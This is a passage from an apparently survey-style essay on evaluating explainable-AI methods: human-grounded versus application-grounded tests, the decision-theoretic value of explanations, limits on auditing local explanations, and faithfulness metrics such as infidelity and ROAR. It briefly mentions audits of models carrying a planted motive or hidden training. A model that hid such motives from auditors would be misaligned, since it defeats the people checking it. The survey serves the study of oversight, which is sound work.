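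Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to find out which simpler tests predict how useful an explanation is in practice. They imagined a matrix with a row for every real-world task and a column for every explanation method. Each entry would record how well people did on that task with that method, such as how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

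With enough entries, a researcher could factorize the matrix. In the simplest version, the entry *m*ᵢⱼ for task *i* and method *j* is approximately **u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ. Here **u**ᵢ is a short list of numbers describing what the task requires, and **v**ⱼ is a list of the same length describing what the method offers. Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict how much a viewer will like a film they haven't seen. Applied to this matrix, it would predict which methods suit a new task.

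Researchers would have to work out what these numbers represent by looking at which tasks came out similar in the calculation, guessing what those tasks have in common, and testing the guess in simpler experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the shared features could include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user is judging one case or looking for general patterns. They expect preventing medical errors at the bedside to resemble spotting abusive posts on social media, since both require a quick decision about a single case. For methods, the features they suggest include the number of basic units in an explanation and whether those units form a hierarchy.

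Nobody appears to have built the matrix. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) still described it as a proposal, and tried to elicit the underlying factors directly instead. The expense, which Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated, is an obvious obstacle. Ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred application-grounded comparisons.

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains a similar-looking table, which shows how important twelve criteria for a good explanation are in six situations, such as auditing a model or getting help with a decision. Each entry is an average rating on a five-point scale. The ratings come from 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers, though the crowd workers did not rate the criteria for improving a model. Completeness scored 4.28 for auditing a model and 3.34 for decision support, which fits the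 different needs of the purchasing committee and the radiologist. These ratings are opinions about what would help, because no participant had to audit a model or make a decision with an explanation.

Nofshin and colleagues came closer to measuring performance. They replaced the columns of methods with columns of properties, partly because results about methods had been hard to generalize. One earlier study had found LIME best for counterfactual simulation, while another had favored an explanation based on typical examples, and neither result showed why. Their approach is to generate explanations optimized for a particular property. A simulated user, a simple program with explicit assumptions about how people learn and remember, uses these explanations to do a task. The researchers then test only the most promising explanations with real people.

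They tried this on three tasks. The simulations predicted that faithfulness would help users predict the model's output and detect its reliance on a forbidden feature. They also predicted that robustness (giving similar inputs similar explanations) would help users predict what happens when the input changes. Experiments with people confirmed both predictions. This is good evidence that the helpful property depends on the task, and it is the kind of validation Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted for functional measures. But two of the three tasks are the simulation exercises from the human-grounded level, so the link to real work is still not established.

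### Other ways of sorting

Nauta and colleagues sort the qualities of an explanation instead of the experiments. They list twelve, all beginning with "co":

- Six concern content. *Correctness* is faithfulness, and *completeness* is how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. *Consistency* means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and *continuity* that similar inputs get similar ones. *Contrastivity* is the ability to answer "why not?" or "what if?", and *covariate complexity* concerns whether the explanation uses concepts that people understand.
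- Three concern presentation: *compactness* (size), *composition* (format) and *confidence* (information about probability).
- Three concern the user. *Context* is relevance to the user's needs, *coherence* is agreement with what the user already believes, and *controllability* is whether the user can influence the explanation.

Correctness and coherence correspond to faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to separate. A heat map that highlights the metal X-ray marker would score well on correctness but badly on coherence, since radiologists don't believe that the marker indicates pneumonia. That map may still be the most valuable one for the purchasing committee, because it shows that the model relies on the marker.

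Coherence is one of the two properties that researchers measured most often. In Nauta's review, about 60 papers measured it automatically by comparing explanations with domain knowledge, while only four automatically tested context, the property closest to usefulness. But Liao's respondents ranked coherence tenth of twelve criteria overall.

Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction also shows that success at the highest of the three levels does not guarantee success at the others. Unfaithful explanations can still help people, as in their punctuation example, so a successful trial with radiologists would not show whether the heat maps are faithful. That matters if the hospital wants to use the maps elsewhere, because the relationship between how good a map looks and whether the flag is correct can reverse, as it did in Hanoi for one of Chapagai's classifiers.

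Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for an experiment that claims to show usefulness in practice:

- a real task, with a measure of success that reflects the organization's goals
- real data from the setting where people will use the system
- real users with the relevant expertise
- sound inference, which includes enough cases and a comparison that isolates the explanation's effect

In their 2020 paper, *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, they listed only the first three as necessary elements, though they also asked for control groups. Requiring sound inference excludes some impressive studies. In one that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize, five anesthesiologists anticipated low blood oxygen better when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. The study compared them only with anesthesiologists who had neither, so the predictions alone could account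 for the whole improvement.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, reviewed research on recommendation systems in its brief *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025). The brief distinguishes tests of *system correctness*, which check whether a system meets its builders' specifications, from tests of *system effectiveness*, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. A heat-map tool could pass every test of correctness and still be of no use to the hospital, because the specifications might not cover the committee's question.

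| Classification | What it sorts | Categories | Does it specify the evaluator's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Experiments | Application-grounded, human-grounded, functionally grounded | Only through the real task at the application-grounded level |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Claims about an explanation | Faithfulness, plausibility | No |
| Nauta and colleagues | Qualities of an explanation | Twelve properties of content, presentation and user | Partly, under "context" |
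| Liao and colleagues | Importance of criteria | Twelve criteria in six situations | The general aim, without the cost of errors |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Requirements for an experiment | Real task, real data, real users, sound inference | Yes, through the task and its measure of success |
| CSET | Aims of a test | Correctness, effectiveness | Only as "intended" use |

### How often researchers test with people

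Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33 percent of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. A quantitative measure appeared in 58 percent, and 22 percent ran a user study. Only 23 percent of the user studies involved domain experts, which is about 5 percent of all the papers.

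Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database and identified 128 (0.7 percent) that tested an explanation with people. This is probably a serious undercount, because they examined only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list omitted "user study", one of the most common terms. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure to only 7 percent. Nauta's 22 percent is about three times that, although it covers only papers that introduce a method and appeared at prominent conferences.

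According to Suh, many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. A count of papers that involve people therefore overstates how many measured whether an explanation helped anyone.

The figures for recommendation systems are similar. CSET found case studies in 88 percent of the papers it reviewed, surveys in 19 percent and operational evaluations in 4 percent, according to *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025). CSET concludes in its brief that researchers strongly favor tests of correctness over tests of effectiveness.

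### Missing decisions and AI evaluators

Most of these classifications describe a test but not the decision it should inform. Two application-grounded studies of the same heat maps could reach opposite results and both be correct if one asked radiologists whether to accept a flag and the other asked committees whether to approve a classifier. Heat maps that reduce total mistakes but cause radiologists to miss more pneumonias could also do more harm than good. Amarasinghe calls for a measure that reflects real goals, which would reveal this harm, but a researcher could meet the definition of an application-grounded evaluation while reporting only overall accuracy.

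Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification also doesn't fit evaluations in which an AI agent uses the explanation. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, and their levels count only people as participants. In an Anthropic study, an AI auditor used a natural-language autoencoder to look for a planted motive. The study can't be application-grounded or human-grounded, because no person did the auditing. It isn't functionally grounded in the usual sense either, because the researchers measured success at an audit rather than a formal property of the explanation.

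Nofshin's simulated users are also programs, but they stand in for people, so their results need checking against people. When an agent will carry out the audits itself, comparing its success rate with and without the explanation measures uplift directly. The same experiment could therefore be a proxy for a hospital where a human committee decides and a direct test for one that leaves the screening to the agent. For any such test, it helps to ask whether the experiment has the same evaluator making the same judgment as in practice.

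Some of the properties may matter less when the evaluator is an agent. Nauta and colleagues include compactness because people can take in only a limited amount at once. An agent that can read ten thousand heat maps might do better with an explanation too long for a person to read.

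## Calculating what an explanation is worth to a decision

An evaluator can calculate the value of an explanation once they have written down the decision and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a hospital group must approve or reject 100 diagnostic classifiers. It knows from experience that about 30 are flawed, perhaps because they depend on X-ray markers, but not which ones. Approving a sound classifier scores 1 point, approving a flawed one scores −2, and rejecting any classifier scores 0. If the group approves everything, it gains 70 points and loses 60, an average of 0.10 per classifier. Rejecting everything scores 0, so without more information the group should approve them all.

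Suppose the group receives an explanation of each classifier, and the explanations raise concerns about 80 percent of the flawed ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. The group rejects those 31 classifiers. Of the 69 it approves, 63 are sound and 6 are flawed, for a total of 63 − 12 = 51 points. The average rises to 0.51, so the explanations are worth 0.41 points per classifier.

| Alarms about flawed classifiers | Alarms about sound classifiers | Best response to an alarm | Score per classifier | Value of the explanation |
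|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | Reject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | Ignore it | 0.10 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 32 of 70 (46%) | Ignore it | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 70 (0%) | Reject | 0.70 | 0.60 |

An explanation that raises alarms about 40 percent of each kind is worth nothing, even if everyone on the committee finds it clear and persuasive. A committee that acted on it would score 0.06, which is worse than if it had never seen the explanation.

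The explanation with 15 and 32 alarms does contain information. A classifier that sets off an alarm has a 32 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 28 percent for one that doesn't. But approving a classifier that has a chance *p* of being flawed scores (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below one third. Both percentages are below that, so the alarm never changes what the group should do.

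The value also depends on the penalties. If the penalty for approving a flawed classifier were 1 point instead of 2, the explanation in the first row would be worth only 0.17.

### The ideal evaluator and three kinds of value

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build a general method on this kind of calculation. They describe a decision by its possible states *s* (sound or flawed), the available actions *a* (approve or reject), a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) that scores each combination, and the probability of each state before any evidence arrives. Evidence of any kind is a *signal*, *V*. They then imagine an ideal evaluator who knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates its beliefs without error by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

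*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ].

Without a signal, the ideal evaluator must choose one action for all cases, and the best such action scores *R*(∅) = max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) ). The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), which is 0.51 − 0.10 = 0.41 for the hospital group's best imperfect explanation. No person or AI agent with the same signal can beat *R*(*V*) on average.

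Let *X* stand for everything the evaluator can observe about a case, *Z* for the explanation, and *A* for the decision that people make without it. Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the most that anyone could gain by telling individual cases apart. It is the same for every explanation, because it describes the task.
- The *human-complementary value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*). It measures how much useful information remains in the cases after people's unaided decisions have captured some of it.
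- The *behavioral value* is the average utility that real evaluators achieve with the explanation minus what they achieve without it. This is uplift, measured in the units of the decision.

Suppose the files on the 100 classifiers contain enough information to identify every flawed one, so that the theoretic value is 0.60. The committee's ordinary tests already catch 18 of the 30 flawed classifiers and reject no sound ones, for a score of 0.46. That leaves a human-complementary value of 0.24. If an explanation raises the committee's score to 0.50, its behavioral value is 0.04, a sixth of the 0.24 available. An explanation that identified only the 18 flawed classifiers the tests already caught would add no value.

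Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends calculating the first two values before recruiting participants. If a task leaves people little room to improve, a study will find no benefit, and readers won't know whether the explanation or the task was the cause.

Guo and colleagues tried these preliminary checks on hospital chest X-rays, where the decision was whether to perform an invasive test for heart disease. Testing a sick patient scored 1, testing a healthy one scored 0, and not testing scored 0.5. Information about individual patients could raise the ideal score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation had room to help. But LIME and SHAP heat maps contained less information about the disease than nearest-example explanations did, and all of them contained far less than the X-rays. A simple rule applied to radiology reports stood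 in for human decisions, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure what physicians would gain.

The method needs a utility function, and people may not agree on one. Guo and colleagues suggest taking the lowest value over a family of possible functions, which protects against choosing the wrong one. This approach doesn't help when an explanation changes what the evaluator cares about. A commenter on Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan for that reason, and the explanation would then look harmful under a score based on repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover such cases.

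### Why a perfect reader of X-rays needs no heat map

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that sounds fatal to most explanations. Their Proposition 1 concerns any explanation *z* that a fixed rule computes from the input *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*. It states that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal evaluator who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

Anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* can apply the rule to work out *z*. So whether the patient's state *s* is sick or well, *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) is 1 for the same single value of *z* and 0 for all others. By Bayes' rule, seeing *z* after *x* and *ŷ* therefore does not change the probability of either state.

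The same reasoning makes the prediction worthless to an ideal evaluator who has all the model's inputs, so the proposition isn't really a criticism of explanations. A perfect reader of X-rays wouldn't need the classifier or its heat map. In this setting, the value of explanations has to come from helping people who can't extract all the information from the X-ray themselves.

Guo and colleagues describe two people who can benefit from an explanation. One perceives the evidence with noise, and may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the disease than how the film does. The other holds accurate beliefs but acts on them carelessly, and can use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is correct. Both need some prior knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know how films, predictions and disease are related can benefit only if the explanation contains the answer,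 such as the probability that the prediction is right.

The purchasing committee's position is different because it is uncertain about a property of the classifier. Two classifiers, one that depends on the marker and one that depends on the lung, could both flag the same film. From the film and the flag alone, even an ideal evaluator could only guess which classifier produced the flag. A faithful heat map would identify the classifier, because the two classifiers' heat maps differ.

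Proposition 1 does not apply here because the rule that produces the heat map is no longer fixed. The rule depends on the classifier, which is now the unknown state, so *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) changes with *s*. The proposition is correct as stated, but Guo and colleagues define an explanation in a way that excludes this case. It would apply if the committee had the classifier's parameters, since an ideal evaluator could compute the heat map from those. An explanation can therefore be new evidence for an auditor who can't see inside the model, while an auditor who can see inside gains only a saving of work, which may be enormous.

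*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) reaches a compatible view from philosophy. It measures how good an explanation is by how much it raises the listener's expected reward. In one example, Bob's neighbor's thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not how fires start. He thinks it equally likely that thatch alone causes them, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. When someone tells him that the house burned because of its thatch, he can rule out drought alone, which bears on whether to replace his own thatched roof. The explanation could help Bob even if he reasoned flawlessly, because he was missing a fact about the mechanism.

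### Two old experiments and a simulated audit

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up the rest. A simple linear classifier labeled 87 percent of them correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

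| What workers saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The label and a heat map of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The reanalysis measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, heat maps had a behavioral value of 0.10 and similar reviews had a value of 0.08. Guo and colleagues point out that people had plenty of room to improve, since their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value.

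But Lai and Tan had also shown some workers a fake heat map, which highlighted words at random, and its behavioral value was 0.07. So most of the benefit of the real heat maps probably had little to do with which words they highlighted. Workers who saw any heat map followed the classifier more often, and following a classifier that is right 87 percent of the time helps people who do no better than chance. Workers agreed with the classifier's label 78.7 percent of the time with real heat maps and 73.4 percent with random ones, so the content had some effect. Yet workers followed correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones in only two of the five conditions Lai and Tan compared, the one with the accuracy statement and the one with random heat maps. Even telling workers that the classifier was about 50 percent accurate made them follow it more often.

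The gain of 0.10 is real, but it would not carry over to a poor classifier. If the labels had been right less often than the workers were, the same push to agree with the labels would have made the workers less accurate. To test whether an explanation informs people, an experiment needs a condition like the random heat map, and few experiments have one.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people used a model's help to judge whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 0.02. Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal evaluator would gain by adding each explanation to people's unaided decisions, and the gain was close to zero in all but one case. They argue that doing this calculation in advance would have predicted the disappointing result.

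That seems right for this experiment, though they made the prediction after the results were known. The deception study is a harder test. Randomly highlighted words contain little information about whether a review is honest, yet they raised accuracy almost as much as the similar reviews did. A calculation based on the information in an explanation can't predict a benefit that comes from deference.

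The third application was a small audit that Guo and colleagues designed themselves, inspired by auditing games with real investigators. They trained one text model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. For each test prompt, they picked one of the models at random, and the evaluator had to decide from the prompt and the model's continuation whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations were descriptions of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and took the place of the human evaluator.

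Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. For an ideal evaluator, the benefit leveled off after three features. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen failed to extract much of the available information.

The audit has several weaknesses:

- The evaluator had to judge a model from a single continuation. A real auditor would read hundreds and choose the prompts.
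- The instructions differed between conditions. Qwen was told to act as a "model security analyst" only when it had the SAE features. This probably matters little, because the same wording came with a gain of 0.00 when Qwen saw one feature.
- The benchmark is hard to interpret. Since the choice of model was random, a prompt alone can't reveal which model received it, and *R*(*X*) should equal *R*(∅). The reported benchmark is higher, probably because the procedure for grouping similar cases sorts them by explanation and prediction before it sorts them by input. The "input" groups then already contain information from the explanation.

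The third point concerns the gap in Proposition 1 in practice. In an audit, the information about the model comes from its behavior and its explanations, so an experimenter should calculate the ceiling from both.

### Checking an answer and learning when to doubt it

Fok and Weld (2023) argue for a simpler rule in *In Search of Verifiability*: an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports that a maze has a path to the exit, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, they can check it in seconds. Similarly, a person can verify an answer about Albert Einstein's birthplace if the AI highlights the sentence that gives it in a reliable source. But highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive does not let the person verify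 that label, because the rest of the review may be negative.

An explanation that lets a person check an AI's answers can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the explanations show exactly when the AI is right, the person can accept those answers and classify the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent.

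Fok and Weld's standard of success is *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 results from published studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and all five teams achieved complementary performance. In 21 of the others, the team did not achieve it, and in the remaining three, the team performed just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

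Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without revealing the answer, if it is correlated with something that matters. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting tool is an example, since nobody could verify an answer by looking at highlighted commas. They are right that verifiability isn't logically necessary. But a user has to learn such a correlation from many cases with known answers, and it has to hold when conditions change. The correlation in Chapagai's heat maps did not always hold. A user can check a path through a maze without relying on such a correlation, whatever the conditions.

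Some of the disagreement is about what to compare results with. Fok and Weld list Lai and Tan's heat maps as a failure because people who had them still did worse than the classifier alone. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues find that the same heat maps have a clear positive value. Both are correct. An organization that could let the classifier decide should compare the person and classifier together with the classifier alone. Where the law or professional duty requires a person to decide, the relevant measure is how much that person's decisions improve.

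Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on single cases. They think explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing, where evaluators need to judge whether a model's reasoning will also work on other cases.

### Auditors who see only decisions and explanations

Those calculations treat an explanation as a signal with known reliability. An auditor often has to establish that reliability first, and the company that supplies the explanations may have reasons to mislead. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much evidence the auditor needs. In its example, a company screens job applications with a model and wants to look fair. Applicants, or a group acting for them, pool the decisions and explanations they received and check whether these are consistent.

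Here, an explanation of the decision at *x* is a pair consisting of a region *R*ₓ around *x* and a simple rule *g*ₓ meant to imitate the model *f* inside that region. The explanation's error rate is how often *g*ₓ and *f* disagree on other cases in the region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have an error rate above a threshold γ.

To test a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the rule's region. Let λ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases, any auditing method will, for some model and set of explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, for fixed tolerances, so the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the regions.

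In models with many inputs, the regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple example in which the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions and the model has to separate the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of the data. With 20 inputs, that fraction is less than one case in a billion, and it would be far smaller with the many thousands of pixels in an X-ray.

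The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular company's explanations may be easier to audit. The framework covers LIME, gradient methods and rule-based explanations called Anchors, but not SHAP, which doesn't define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that Anchors can be auditable when a model has only a few inputs, so their claim that groups of users can never audit explanations is too strong. Passing the audit would not prove much, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

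The most important condition is that the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who can submit new inputs can move the marker on the first film, as DeGrave and colleagues did, instead of waiting for a second film that resembles it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, which seems right.

Companies that want to keep their models secret can use cryptography as a partial alternative. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol that lets a company prove, without revealing its model, that it computed an explanation correctly from that model. This rules out invented explanations, but the company could still have trained the model to give biased predictions together with innocent-looking explanations.

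### One attribution, opposite models

Even an honest, correctly computed explanation may not answer the auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its feature scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over a set of comparison cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients, two popular methods, have both properties.

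Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment from credit score alone. It predicts 0.7 for an applicant with a score of 600, and its average prediction over all applicants is 0.5. Completeness forces the score's attribution to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, whether a slightly higher score would raise the prediction, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The attribution compares the applicant with people whose scores may be very different, but the applicant wants to know how a small change in their own score would affect the prediction.

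Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. An evaluator looks at an attribution and decides between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, such as whether it responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting the response when it exists, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly reporting that it doesn't. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

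specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The explanation that flagged 40 percent of both sound and flawed classifiers had a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.6. These add up to 1, the same total that random guessing achieves on average.

The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously, that some comparison cases lie outside the neighborhood of interest, and that the model could be any member of a rich family, a condition neural networks easily meet. Sensitivity and specificity are measured on the least favorable model in that family. SHAP could therefore work well on most of the models engineers train without contradicting the theorem.

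Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict which way the output would move and whether it was sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was severe because it involved single pixels. A hospital's marker covers many pixels, so the result doesn't show that a heat map would miss the marker.

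An auditor who knows what to look for can often skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that randomly changing a feature will eventually reveal any response above a chosen size, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, an auditor tests whether changes of up to 5 percent in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 queries detect such a response over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, five queries are enough by their formula. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical only when the auditor has a specific suspicion to test.

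In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask the broader question of how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models that would give the observed output for a case, and keep those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its members could fit random labels. By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

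An explanation can fail this demanding standard and still settle a particular question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reveals whether the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, even though it leaves almost everything else about the model open. The results matter most for an auditor who hopes to learn about a model in general from explanations of single cases. Günther and colleagues show that such explanations would be informative if the model were guaranteed to be simple or to have an output that changes only gradually, or if each explanation held for a whole neighborhood of cases. A regulator could ask a developer for either such a guarantee or such an explanation.

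Retraining causes another problem when two features carry nearly the same information. At Mount Sinai, for example, both the marker and the inverted colors of the emergency department's scanners could reveal where a film came from. One trained copy of a classifier may rely on the marker and another, equally accurate, on the colors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to the next, and rank every feature. A committee that approves a classifier because the marker ranks low would have to check the ranking again every time the supplier retrains the classifier.

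## Automatic tests of faithfulness

The theorems about attribution describe what can go wrong with some model. To find out how well an explanation matches a particular model, researchers usually run an automatic test. A program changes the input or the model and checks whether the result is what one would expect from the explanation. These tests don't need human participants, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

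### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Some explanations simply pick out part of the input, such as the words that led a model to call a film review positive. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two scores for these in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models. Let *s* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, *x* the full text, and *R* the selected words. Then

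comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone).

Good scores are high comprehensiveness, which means that the model loses confidence without the selected words, and low sufficiency, which means that those words alone nearly preserve the answer. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.30 without the selected words and 0.85 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. *ERASER* also scores how well the selected words match those marked by human annotators, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their metrics were the best, and they called measuring faithfulness an open question.

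Feature attributions give every feature a number, so they allow a more detailed test. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) treat an attribution φ as a forecast. If someone subtracts a change *I* from the input, the attribution predicts that the output *f* will fall by φ · *I*, the sum of each feature's score times its change. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that forecast:

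infidelity(φ) = E over *I* of [ ( φ · *I* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) )² ].

A perfect infidelity score is zero. The evaluator has to choose which changes *I* to average over, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this choice can determine which method scores best. The gradient is the best possible explanation when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Occlusion, which records how much the output changes when each feature is deleted, is best when the changes delete one whole feature at a time. The values that SHAP estimates are best when the changes delete groups of features under a particular weighting. This result unifies the methods, as Yeh and colleagues point out, but it also makes an infidelity score hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know which changes were used.

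They also study *sensitivity*, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Lower sensitivity counts as better, but they point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. For example, a heat map that highlighted the top left corner of every X-ray would get one.

### A model with two sufficient causes

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present in the input. An explanation cites only feature one. With feature one alone, the model still outputs 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. If feature one is deleted, feature two keeps the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score.

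| Explanation | Output from the named features alone | Output without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Features one and two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An irrelevant feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that names both features gets perfect scores on the two metrics, but it would get the same scores if the model required both features to be present. A reader therefore cannot use these metrics to distinguish between the two very different models.

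Infidelity gives yet another set of answers. If the test deletes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution gives both features a score of 0. If the test deletes both together, the output falls by 1, and any two scores that add to 1 are perfect, including 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

This could easily happen at a hospital. A pneumonia classifier might flag any film that has either of two signs that it came from Mount Sinai, the metal marker or the inverted colors. A heat map highlights the marker. The purchasing committee covers the marker on a film that has both signs, and the output doesn't change because the inverted colors still trigger the flag. The committee wrongly concludes that the map was wrong and the marker is harmless. The classifier would stop flagging films at a hospital whose films have neither sign.

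### Deleting pixels and retraining the network

Deletion tests for images work like comprehensiveness. A program removes pixels in the order the heat map ranks them, and a fast drop in the model's score counts in the map's favor. But an image has no blank state, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with something, such as gray or random noise. The resulting image doesn't look like anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone.

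Hooker and colleagues measured the extent of this problem using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly labels 76.68 percent of test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

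Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher computes a heat map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The further its accuracy falls, the better the map was at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods this way on three collections of photographs, removing between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and training five networks each time. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals) all did worse than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

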